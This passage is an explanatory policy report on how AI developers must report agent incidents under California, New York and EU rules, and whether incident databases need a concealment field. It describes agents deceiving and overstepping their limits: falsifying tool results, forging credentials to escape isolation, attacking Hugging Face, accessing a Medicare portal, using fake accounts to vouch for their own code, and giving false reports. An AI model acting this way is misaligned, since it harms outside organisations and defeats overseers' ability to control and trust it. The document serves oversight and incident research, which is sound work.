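None of these rules requires a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its agent, though data-breach laws may if personal data leaked. Outsiders may not learn whether OpenAI filed a report with California about the Hugging Face incident, because the state doesn't have to release such reports and its yearly summary will not name companies.

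SB 53 also lets members of the public report an incident, although the state is required to review only developers' reports. The law protects employees who manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority. This protection matters for concealment because an employee may know about an early alert that the company has decided isn't reportable. Audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, could also uncover such alerts if the auditor examines the incidents a company chose not to report. In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect.

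### California's rule on deception

Under SB 53, a reportable incident includes a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The words "against the frontier developer" exclude most of the concealment in this field. An agent that lies to a shop owner about a damaged file deceives a user, and the AISI agent that vouched for its own code through fake accounts deceived an outside party. Neither act alone meets the definition.

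The exclusion for tests is sensible because developers deliberately give models opportunities to deceive them, and they would have a reason to run fewer such tests if they had to report every deception. Apollo's simulated research task, in which Astra sometimes falsified data labels, would probably fall under the exclusion. But the exclusion also means the state may never receive a report of the clearest early evidence that a model will deceive.

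"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

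The deception has to show that the risk of this harm has "materially increased", but it doesn't have to cause any of the harm. The California Legislature did not define that phrase or say what the increase should be measured against.

### Would the attack on Hugging Face have counted?

This is an analysis of published facts, not a finding by a court or regulator. Deception is the only one of SB 53's four triggers that could apply to the attack. The other three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and no published account reports any of these.

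| Requirement | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | OpenAI describes its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; the law also covers unreleased models | Very likely |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents falsified tool results and used forged credentials on OpenAI's package server | Probably |
| An aim of subverting controls or monitoring | The credentials gave agents control of a server that was part of their isolation; the false results were meant for a scorer | Probably |
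| Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | ExploitGym measures the ability to break into software | Probably |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control | Arguable |

The second and third requirements are harder to satisfy together than the table suggests. The false tool results are plainly deceptive, but they were small trials aimed at a scorer that was not switched on. The forged credentials defeated a real control, but OpenAI could call that ordinary hacking, because if every forged credential counts as a deceptive technique, so does a large share of computer intrusions. The law requires that a model use deception "to subvert" controls. That phrase describes a purpose, so an unsuccessful attempt could still qualify.

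OpenAI would have a weak argument if it also claimed that the exclusion applies because ExploitGym is a hacking test and the company had deliberately disabled some safeguards. The exclusion covers deception of the developer, not hacking in general, and OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions unintended.

The most doubtful point is whether the incident met the law's risk threshold. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Agents that can do this to a software company might do great damage at a hospital or an electricity supplier. But the agents' destructive commands to the cloud service were only simulations, and nobody has published an estimate of how close the agents came to the threshold.

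OpenAI also says that its agents' activity against its own infrastructure did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, some of the deception and most of the danger occurred in separate chains of events, but the legal test is whether the deception itself demonstrated the risk.

On balance, the attack should have been reportable, because agents used deception to escape control and an unsupervised cyberattack followed. But a developer could reasonably have argued otherwise, which is a weakness in a rule that relies on developers to classify their own incidents.

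The deadline is uncertain too, because it depends on which discovery starts the reporting period. The New York dates are hypothetical because the RAISE Act was not in force.

| What investigators had found | Date | California's deadline | New York's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using the package server as a message board and a way through the network | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Agents had administrator control of the server | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
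| OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |
| Agents had falsified tool results | About 16 August | 31 August | 19 August |

The findings of 27 June showed a loss of control but not clearly deception. The 5 July findings are stronger evidence of deception, because responders found an account that agents had created for themselves. A report filed 15 days after those findings, at California's deadline, would have arrived a week after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed three days before the break-in began. But SB 53 gives California's office no power to stop a test, so an earlier report would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

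The EU code is easier to apply because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches regardless of what the agent said or hid. A signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. Its public statement of 21 July would not have met this duty, because the report must go to the AI Office.

OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover its internal research model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research prototypes that have not yet reached the market. That argument would not exempt GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose agents also ran code on Hugging Face's machines. Sol was running with reduced safeguards, but under the code of practice, versions with few or no safeguards count as the same model.

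### What Article 73 asks of investigators

Article 73 is the only one of these rules that directly limits how a company may investigate. After reporting a serious incident, the provider (usually the system's developer) must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

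Suppose an agent that screens job applications skips 300 of them but records them as read, resulting in unlawful discrimination. The provider can copy the transcripts, logs and settings at once and rerun the task on an isolated copy, because neither step changes the live agent. It should tell the authority what it plans to change before it rewrites the live agent's instructions, installs a new model version or clears the agent's stored memory. Asking the agent to explain itself may also alter the system if the agent keeps a memory of the conversation, so the provider should copy the session first.

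The provider has to inform the authority but doesn't need its permission. Repairs seem to fall under the same limit, because the article treats corrective action as part of the investigation. Emergency measures, such as pausing the agent or revoking its password, are harder to classify. It would make little sense for the article to ban stopping an agent that is still causing harm, so a provider should stop it, preserve what it can and inform the authority immediately. The article allows an incomplete first report, so an unfinished analysis isn't a reasonable excuse for delay.

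This rule protects evidence from the investigator, but an agent with access to its own logs can still edit them while the provider prepares its notice. The rule also applies only after an incident has come to light. The code of practice deals better with the period before that. According to one of its recitals, relevant information may already have been lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories should keep records beforehand. They must also keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years.

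### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September. On 6 October, the company conceded that its response had been inadequate.

The government therefore heard about the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI learned of it on an unspecified day in August, so it took between 44 and 74 days to detect the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Whichever day it was, detection took longer than reporting.

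None of the American or European rules required a report to Canberra, but their deadlines are useful for comparison. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed the code's five-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline if it had learned of the access at any time in August.

A stricter deadline would have shortened only the second part of the delay, because all these reporting periods start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one. An agent that hides its actions therefore also postpones the deadline. It is unclear from the dates whether the agent concealed anything in this case.

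The delay also affects what an investigator can still check. The affected organisation can preserve its own evidence only once somebody tells it to look. If either side had kept its logs for only 30 days, the records from 18 June would have disappeared in mid-July, before OpenAI knew it needed them.

### What developers promise voluntarily

In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the AI community "does not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or uses methods its developer did not intend. OpenAI said it was developing a framework and would share it "soon", but gave no date.

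Developers often have no clear duty to report agent misconduct that stops short of serious harm. When an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, no rule clearly obliged it to tell anyone outside the company. The EU code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, and it requires signatories to report patterns of near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident. California's rule on deception could cover earlier warnings, but only above its high threshold.

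The statement goes too far for attacks on outside organisations, because the EU code already specifies a recipient, deadlines and contents for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. The code's reporting commitment also covers the whole life of a model. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for such reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the form as following the code. OpenAI could start from that form. Its framework would add most by specifying which near misses OpenAI will report, who will receive the reports and when the reporting period starts.

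OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it has not accepted the code's fixed deadlines.

Companies' past disclosures are more informative than their promises, and they show that a company can publish a useful notice within days. Hugging Face published its first notice three days after shutting out the agents. OpenAI went public one day after connecting its tests to that attack, and Anthropic did so six days after finding its first three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the false tip to Philadelphia police about 11 days after discovering it.

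They also make OpenAI's delay over Medicare harder to excuse. OpenAI probably acted quickly in July partly because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and was looking for the attacker. A developer has less reason to hurry when no victim has announced the incident, so a legal deadline would help most in those cases.

The code also commits signatories to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media posts, and to tell outsiders how to report them. OpenAI might have learned about the German wiki sooner if there had been a clear address for reporting it.

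### Disclosure in stages

The code's timetable for reporting to regulators can be adapted for public reports. Signatories first report the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and their response. They then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving it. If a company lacks some of the required information, its report must state what is missing.

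California and New York allow but do not require a developer to amend its first report. That is too weak when an agent hid its actions, because the first report often relies on records that later prove false. New York could still fix this, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state consider requiring further information after an incident.

The schedule below is a proposal based on the code and the incidents of 2026.

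| Stage | Timing | What it should state |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within a week of linking an agent to the incident | What the records show, with dates; the model, if known; whether the agent has stopped; which records it could have altered; what remains unknown; the date of the next update |
| Dated updates | After any important change, and at least every four weeks | The old claim, the new claim and the evidence for the change; any further affected parties; which systems and dates the search has covered |
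| Full report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident | The sequence of events from the earliest warning; who knew of each warning; what the agent falsified, in general terms, and how investigators found out; likely causes; limits of the search; the reason for each redaction |

A first notice can be short. After the upload from the mail-order shop, the company that supplied the agent could write: "At about 2 p.m. today, an agent using our software sent a customer file to an outside website. The agent's transcript does not show the upload, so we are checking it against other records. We have stopped the agent and revoked its key. We do not know whether anyone has opened the file. We will publish an update on Friday."

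This notice reports the mismatch without calling it record tampering, because a software fault might still explain it. The notice also leaves out motive. If the company later establishes tampering, it can add that finding without withdrawing anything.

A full report needs more time, but it should still have a deadline. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after linking its agents to Hugging Face. If the incident was resolved on 29 July, when OpenAI stopped the last known version of the model, the code's deadline for a final report would have been 27 September, a month after OpenAI published. OpenAI's timing was therefore reasonable, even though parts of its inquiry were unfinished.

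### How early should the public know?

An early notice is more likely to contain mistakes. Hugging Face's wrong guesses about the attacking model did little damage because the company presented them as possibilities. Naming an innocent company would have been much worse, so a first notice should say who was responsible for an attack only when records from two separate systems support it.

California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements they made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This exemption gives developers less reason to delay reporting for fear of legal liability. A developer that learned of a mistake and didn't correct it would have a harder time claiming it.

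Disclosing too much technical detail could help someone repeat the attack. OpenAI handled this risk well with the package server. On 6 July, the day after responders found that agents controlled the server, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the server's software. It published a technical account on 26 August, after working with JFrog on corrections. But a company can keep a vulnerability secret and still disclose the incident. OpenAI could have said in early July that agents had taken over an internal server, without explaining how.

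Details about detection need similar care, because agents can read published material and plan around it, as the July agents did with ExploitGym's paper. The developer should say in its public report that investigators found false tool results by comparing them with other records, but it can share the exact search methods privately with evaluators and other developers.

The affected organisation should hear first, within hours if an agent may still have access or working credentials. It needs time to replace passwords, preserve its logs and check statements about its systems. It may prefer to stay anonymous, like the company OpenAI calls "Organization 1". A developer can usually respect that wish and still describe what its agent did. But the affected organisation should not be able to delay publication indefinitely, since other organisations may need to search for the same intruder.

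These interests support a delay of days in most cases. A longer delay is justified when publication would expose an unfixed vulnerability or interfere with stopping an agent that is still active. In those cases, the developer should give the authorities its full findings at once and agree on a date for the public notice, so that the incident doesn't stay secret for months because a repair is unfinished.

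## Does concealment need its own category in incident databases?

Researchers and regulators use incident databases to look for patterns that no single case could show. Three large public ones, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker, sort incidents mainly by the harm, the system and the parties involved. So someone who wants to know how often agents hide their actions has to read the entries one by one, and many of the relevant cases aren't in the databases.

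### How three databases build their entries

Anyone can submit a published source to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new record. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures rank highest as sources. A first-hand social media post is acceptable only if it is the sole direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. The editors don't decide whether an allegation is true, so they write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are unsettled. When later reporting undermines an entry, they are supposed to correct it openly, or remove it if the evidence no longer supports AI involvement.

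These rules work better for recording harm than for recording concealment. Editors keep descriptions to about 500 characters and usually leave out their own interpretation of intent. They normally exclude errors that stay inside a test, and they usually don't count a near harm if a built-in safeguard stopped it. So if an agent falsified its record in a laboratory and set off the developer's monitor, the case would rarely be listed as an incident. The closest existing label is "information integrity", which covers harm to the reliability of a record system or communication channel. An editor could apply it to a falsified log, but the same label would apply if a person had used an AI tool to corrupt the log.

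The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates much of this work. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes a monitor that finds incidents in reputable news outlets in real time, with plans to accept outside submissions. The paper mentions human review for the AI Incident Database but not for the monitor. A model writes the summary for each monitor entry and the reason for treating the event as an incident. Both are marked "AI generated", and a notice warns readers not to present them as the OECD's official view.

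Machine-written text can present a contested claim as fact. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent acted "after misinterpreting a routine task" and customers lost their records. No published evidence establishes that cause, and the entry doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* describes the agent as ignoring a critical safety rule. But if the inbox's owner is right that her rule had dropped out of the text the model was working from, the agent had no rule to ignore, at least until she told it to stop. Both entries are accurately labeled "Economic/Property" harm, but searching by that label can't separate agents that admitted the damage from agents that hid it.

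The MIT tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, and a language model labels them by cause, risk and severity of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents, about twice the 750 that *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted. Simon Mylius, one of the tracker's developers, told TIME that it is very difficult to see patterns in the data without such structure.

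The labels cover which party caused the risk and whether it did so intentionally. The intent label doesn't capture concealment, because an agent can intend an action without intending to hide it. An incident would count as intentional if an agent deliberately deleted a database and said so at once, or if a fraudster used a cloned voice. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the proportion of intentional incidents has been rising. It also finds a clear rise in fraud and scams, which probably explains part of that trend.

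The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares the model's labels with a consensus of human reviewers on ten incidents. Ten cases are enough to find obvious faults, but not to measure how well a model detects something as rare as record tampering. The tracker shows a confidence rating for each classification, but it relies on other people's reports, so a mistake in a report can carry over into the labels. Correcting the report can fix the labels only after the model processes the record again.

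### Where the OECD's form could hold concealment

Perset and colleagues also designed a common form that countries could use to exchange reports. They started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. None of the 29 is specifically for recording whether the AI system misreported or hid what it did, but reporters could include that information under several of them.

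| Field | Mandatory? | What it could record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Description | Yes | Any account of the concealment | Free text, which nobody can count without reading it |
| 3. How the system relates to the incident | Yes | "Other", with an explanation | The listed answers are causes, such as malfunction or human error |
| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | A person's instruction to hide something | Concerns how people used the system |
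| 22. Link to the AI model | No | A tendency of the model to misreport | Short answer; needs evidence about the model |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | No | Repeated runs that show how often it happens | Few reporters have the necessary access |
| 29. Additional information | No | Which records the agent could have altered | Free text, easily left blank |

If two regulators received the same case, one might describe the falsified log under field 2 while the other left it out. Both forms would be complete, but neither country could count such cases later. The form also covers only what to report, and AI Investigations points out that it gives no guidance on establishing the facts. Perset and colleagues expect national authorities to adapt the form, so adding a question about concealment would not require a new international framework.

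### METR's catalogue

METR catalogues agent incidents by the agent's conduct instead of the harm. An incident qualifies if the agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. As of June 2026, the catalogue listed 44 incidents, most of them collected for a risk assessment METR carried out in February and March. METR does not appear to have published a newer count by early October, so the July attack is not included.

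| Where the incidents came from | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (its published safety reports on its models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR rates each incident separately for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception is any step to avoid detection or conceal evidence, including lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a falsehood, and choosing methods that are less likely to be caught.

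Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades incidents within each tier by how hard the overreach would have been for a person and how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself. If it graded one of them leniently, that incident could move within its tier but not into another.

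Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Since no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This offers limited reassurance because the catalogue contains only incidents that somebody caught. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

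The 57% share with both elements isn't a rate for agents in general. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked the most interesting after a quick, informal review. For the public cases, an AI agent searched published documents, and METR kept every individual incident described in enough detail, except those from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's models account for 21 of the 24 public cases largely because Anthropic describes such incidents in its system cards, and a developer that published nothing would have no cases.

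The two scales are the most useful part of the design because they separate facts that a single rating would merge. On the published evidence, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would rate high for overreach and low for deception. The agent in the mail-order shop stayed within its task but gave a false report, so it would rate only for deception.

### Incidents from social media

Databases built on news stories tend to miss cases that are technical or cause little damage. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for such cases on X, the social network, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and Mylius also helped to develop the MIT tracker. They worked in four stages:

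1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap model discarded 94.6% of them. It had instructions to keep anything doubtful, and left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read those posts and their images and scored each out of 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when unsure. It gave 895 posts at least 5.
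4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The headline term, "scheming-related", covers more than concealment. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of something that looks like misalignment, covertness or both, so an agent that openly ignored an instruction can qualify. In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. The columnist Bordoloi complained that the report relies on its language where it should rely on data. He is right on this point, because the count of 698 includes incidents in which the agent hid nothing.

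Databases would also count the study differently. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the nearly 700 cases in one entry. The AI Incident Database might record none of them, because its editors usually treat a study of a pattern as an "issue" unless someone submits the individual events.

To test the scoring, two experts and nine models rated 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

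κ = 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ.

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of posts that one rater scored *i* and the other *j*, *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² penalises large disagreements most. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus.

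Those are good results for the scale as a whole, but the number of incidents depends on the cut-off between 4 and 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, and 29 scored 7. If Opus 4.6 scored every incident one point too high, only 182 would remain. Some of the 52 test posts were also chosen as examples of the behaviour, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts passed. If the model wrongly passed 0.3% of the 183,420 screened posts, that would account for about 550 of the 895 that passed, and a test on 52 posts could not detect such a small error rate.

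The growth in incidents is better supported than the total. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while screened posts rose 1.7-fold and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. A constant error rate would have produced growth of only about 1.7-fold, so it can't explain the rise. But the rise doesn't show that agents became more likely to misbehave, because people may have used agents more or posted better evidence, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of agent runs, which only developers have.

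A single post is even weaker evidence, because someone can forge a screenshot or crop out the prompt that caused the behaviour. The researchers relied mainly on the model to weed out such cases. In at least seven of their published examples, the evidence includes the agent's own later admission. One coding agent supposedly said it invented results "so you'd stop being angry", but the user's anger may have prompted that explanation.

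Other posts contain something a third party could check. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files to disk and confirmed it twice when the user asked, but the files did not exist. If the disk and the full transcript confirm this, the case proves that a model can make such a false claim in ordinary use. Without them, the post is only a lead, which a developer can use to identify the transcript to save before the retention period ends, and which may suggest an experiment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. The comparison holds if somebody investigates the reports afterwards.

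### The case for a category

Concealment changes what an investigator should do first. If a database showed that a model had falsified tool results in an earlier incident, the next team would ask for network logs on the first day instead of relying on the transcript. METR had no such warning in July and discovered the falsified entries only on its third visit.

A concealment category would also let regulators track whether agents are hiding their actions more often. A regulator can already see from harm labels whether property damage by AI systems is rising, but not whether more of the agents involved misreported it. Harm labels are least useful when concealment failed or caused no further damage. Those cases are the best early warnings because people can still act on them with little effort.

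### The case against

A concealment category would require editors to judge intent, which Atherton and McGregor generally tell them to leave out. This objection is much weaker if the label implies no motive. But an editor would still need to know what the agent had seen, and AI Investigations notes that open incident databases hold none of the evidence an investigation needs. Readers of the same public material can also reach very different conclusions, as they did in the Matplotlib case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think misalignment explains the case better than malicious instructions do, partly because the agent's owner published its instructions. AI Investigations says that nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent and that its autonomy is contested.

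A category for concealment would also overlap with the categories for harm, because it would describe how an agent behaved rather than what it damaged, and most serious cases involve both. If a database allows only one category per incident, the editor has to leave out either the concealment or the harm. The OECD avoids this by allowing several harm labels per incident, but an extra label for concealment still couldn't record doubt about the evidence.

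Labelling errors matter more when concealment is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,600 incidents involve concealment. A model labels 32 of them correctly but mislabels 3% of the other 1,560, which is about 47 incidents. The database would then list 79 cases of concealment, 47 of them wrongly. If the number of ordinary incidents doubled, the category would grow to about 126 cases even if no more agents hid anything.

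A separate category might also lead companies to report less. Ranking companies by the number of deceptive incidents in METR's catalogue would penalise Anthropic for publishing its system cards. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by letting pilots, mechanics and others report incidents in confidence, and Turri and Dzombak (2022) count more than a million reports in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. A database that copies its cases from news stories can't offer confidentiality. The risk of reduced reporting is mainly an argument against ranking companies, however, and Atherton and McGregor already warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety comparisons without knowing how much each system was used.

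### A separate field

A database could keep its harm categories and record concealment in a field of its own. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident* registry already codes each event separately for who acted, how, what the agent could touch, whether a safeguard held and whether real harm followed. Enkrypt AI sells security products and has an interest in a long list, but the design doesn't depend on that. A field for concealment would need four parts:

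- **Form:** what the agent did, such as making a false report or tampering with a record.
- **Target:** the user, the developer, an automated check, an outside party or another agent.
- **Effect:** whether the concealment delayed discovery, defeated a check, achieved nothing or had an unknown result.
- **Strength of evidence:** confirmed, assessed or unknown, with the record that supports it and the date of any correction.

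The concealment field should also distinguish "none found" from "not investigated". Otherwise, a blank entry for an incident that no one investigated would look like a finding that the agent hid nothing.

Three incidents can test the two approaches. Under a scheme with one category per incident, an editor might choose as follows.

| Incident | Category chosen | What the choice loses |
|---|---|---|
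| Replit database deletion, 2025 | Data loss | The agent's false statement that nobody could restore the data |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intrusion | The falsified tool results |
| AISI cyber test, July 2026 | Concealment | The attempt to put malicious code into public software |

Another editor could reasonably file all three under concealment, or none, so the category's count could be anywhere from zero to three without either editor making a mistake.

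| Incident | Form | Target | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | False statement about recovery | User | No lasting effect; the user recovered the data | Falsehood confirmed; whether the agent had contrary information unknown |
| Replit | Invented records | Probably the user | Unknown | Unknown; reported but never independently verified |
| Hugging Face | Falsified tool results | Scorer | None found; the scorer was not switched on | Confirmed by results that could not have been genuine |
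| Hugging Face | Code change titled as a routine diagnostic | Hugging Face | Unknown | Title confirmed by a transcript; purpose assessed |
| AISI | Fake accounts that vouched for the agent's code | A software project's maintainer | Failed; the maintainer rejected the code | Confirmed by AISI's review |

This table records distinctions that the single category can't. Concealment is possible in all three incidents and confirmed in two, and record tampering is confirmed in one. Concealment has not been shown to have delayed discovery in any of them. The PocketOS deletion would be marked "unknown" because Crane has not published what the agent told him before he asked about the damage.

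A separate field also has drawbacks. Anyone who wants a single headline number has to decide what strength of evidence to accept. An incident with falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts takes up one row, just like an incident with a single misleading title. The field also doesn't record the order of events, so a reader can't see that the AISI agent edited its earlier activity only after someone had challenged it. *AI Incident Collection*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a trade-off between data that people can analyse and context that helps them understand. The written description therefore has to stay. Editors would also need more time per case, and in many cases they could write only "unknown" under strength of evidence.

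The field is still the better choice because trends may not be meaningful unless confirmed cases are counted separately. It would also be easy to add to the AI Incident Database, which already applies several classification systems to the same incidents. The field should cover "issues" as well as incidents, since otherwise most tampering in tests would be missed. In the OECD's form, the field's four parts could follow the mandatory description.

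Old records are a bigger problem. If editors fill in the field only for new cases, concealment will seem to begin in the year they added the field. Atherton and McGregor recommend that editors revise old entries in planned batches and record the changes. The first batch could cover agent incidents since the Replit deletion, and a person should check every row marked "confirmed" against its cited evidence.
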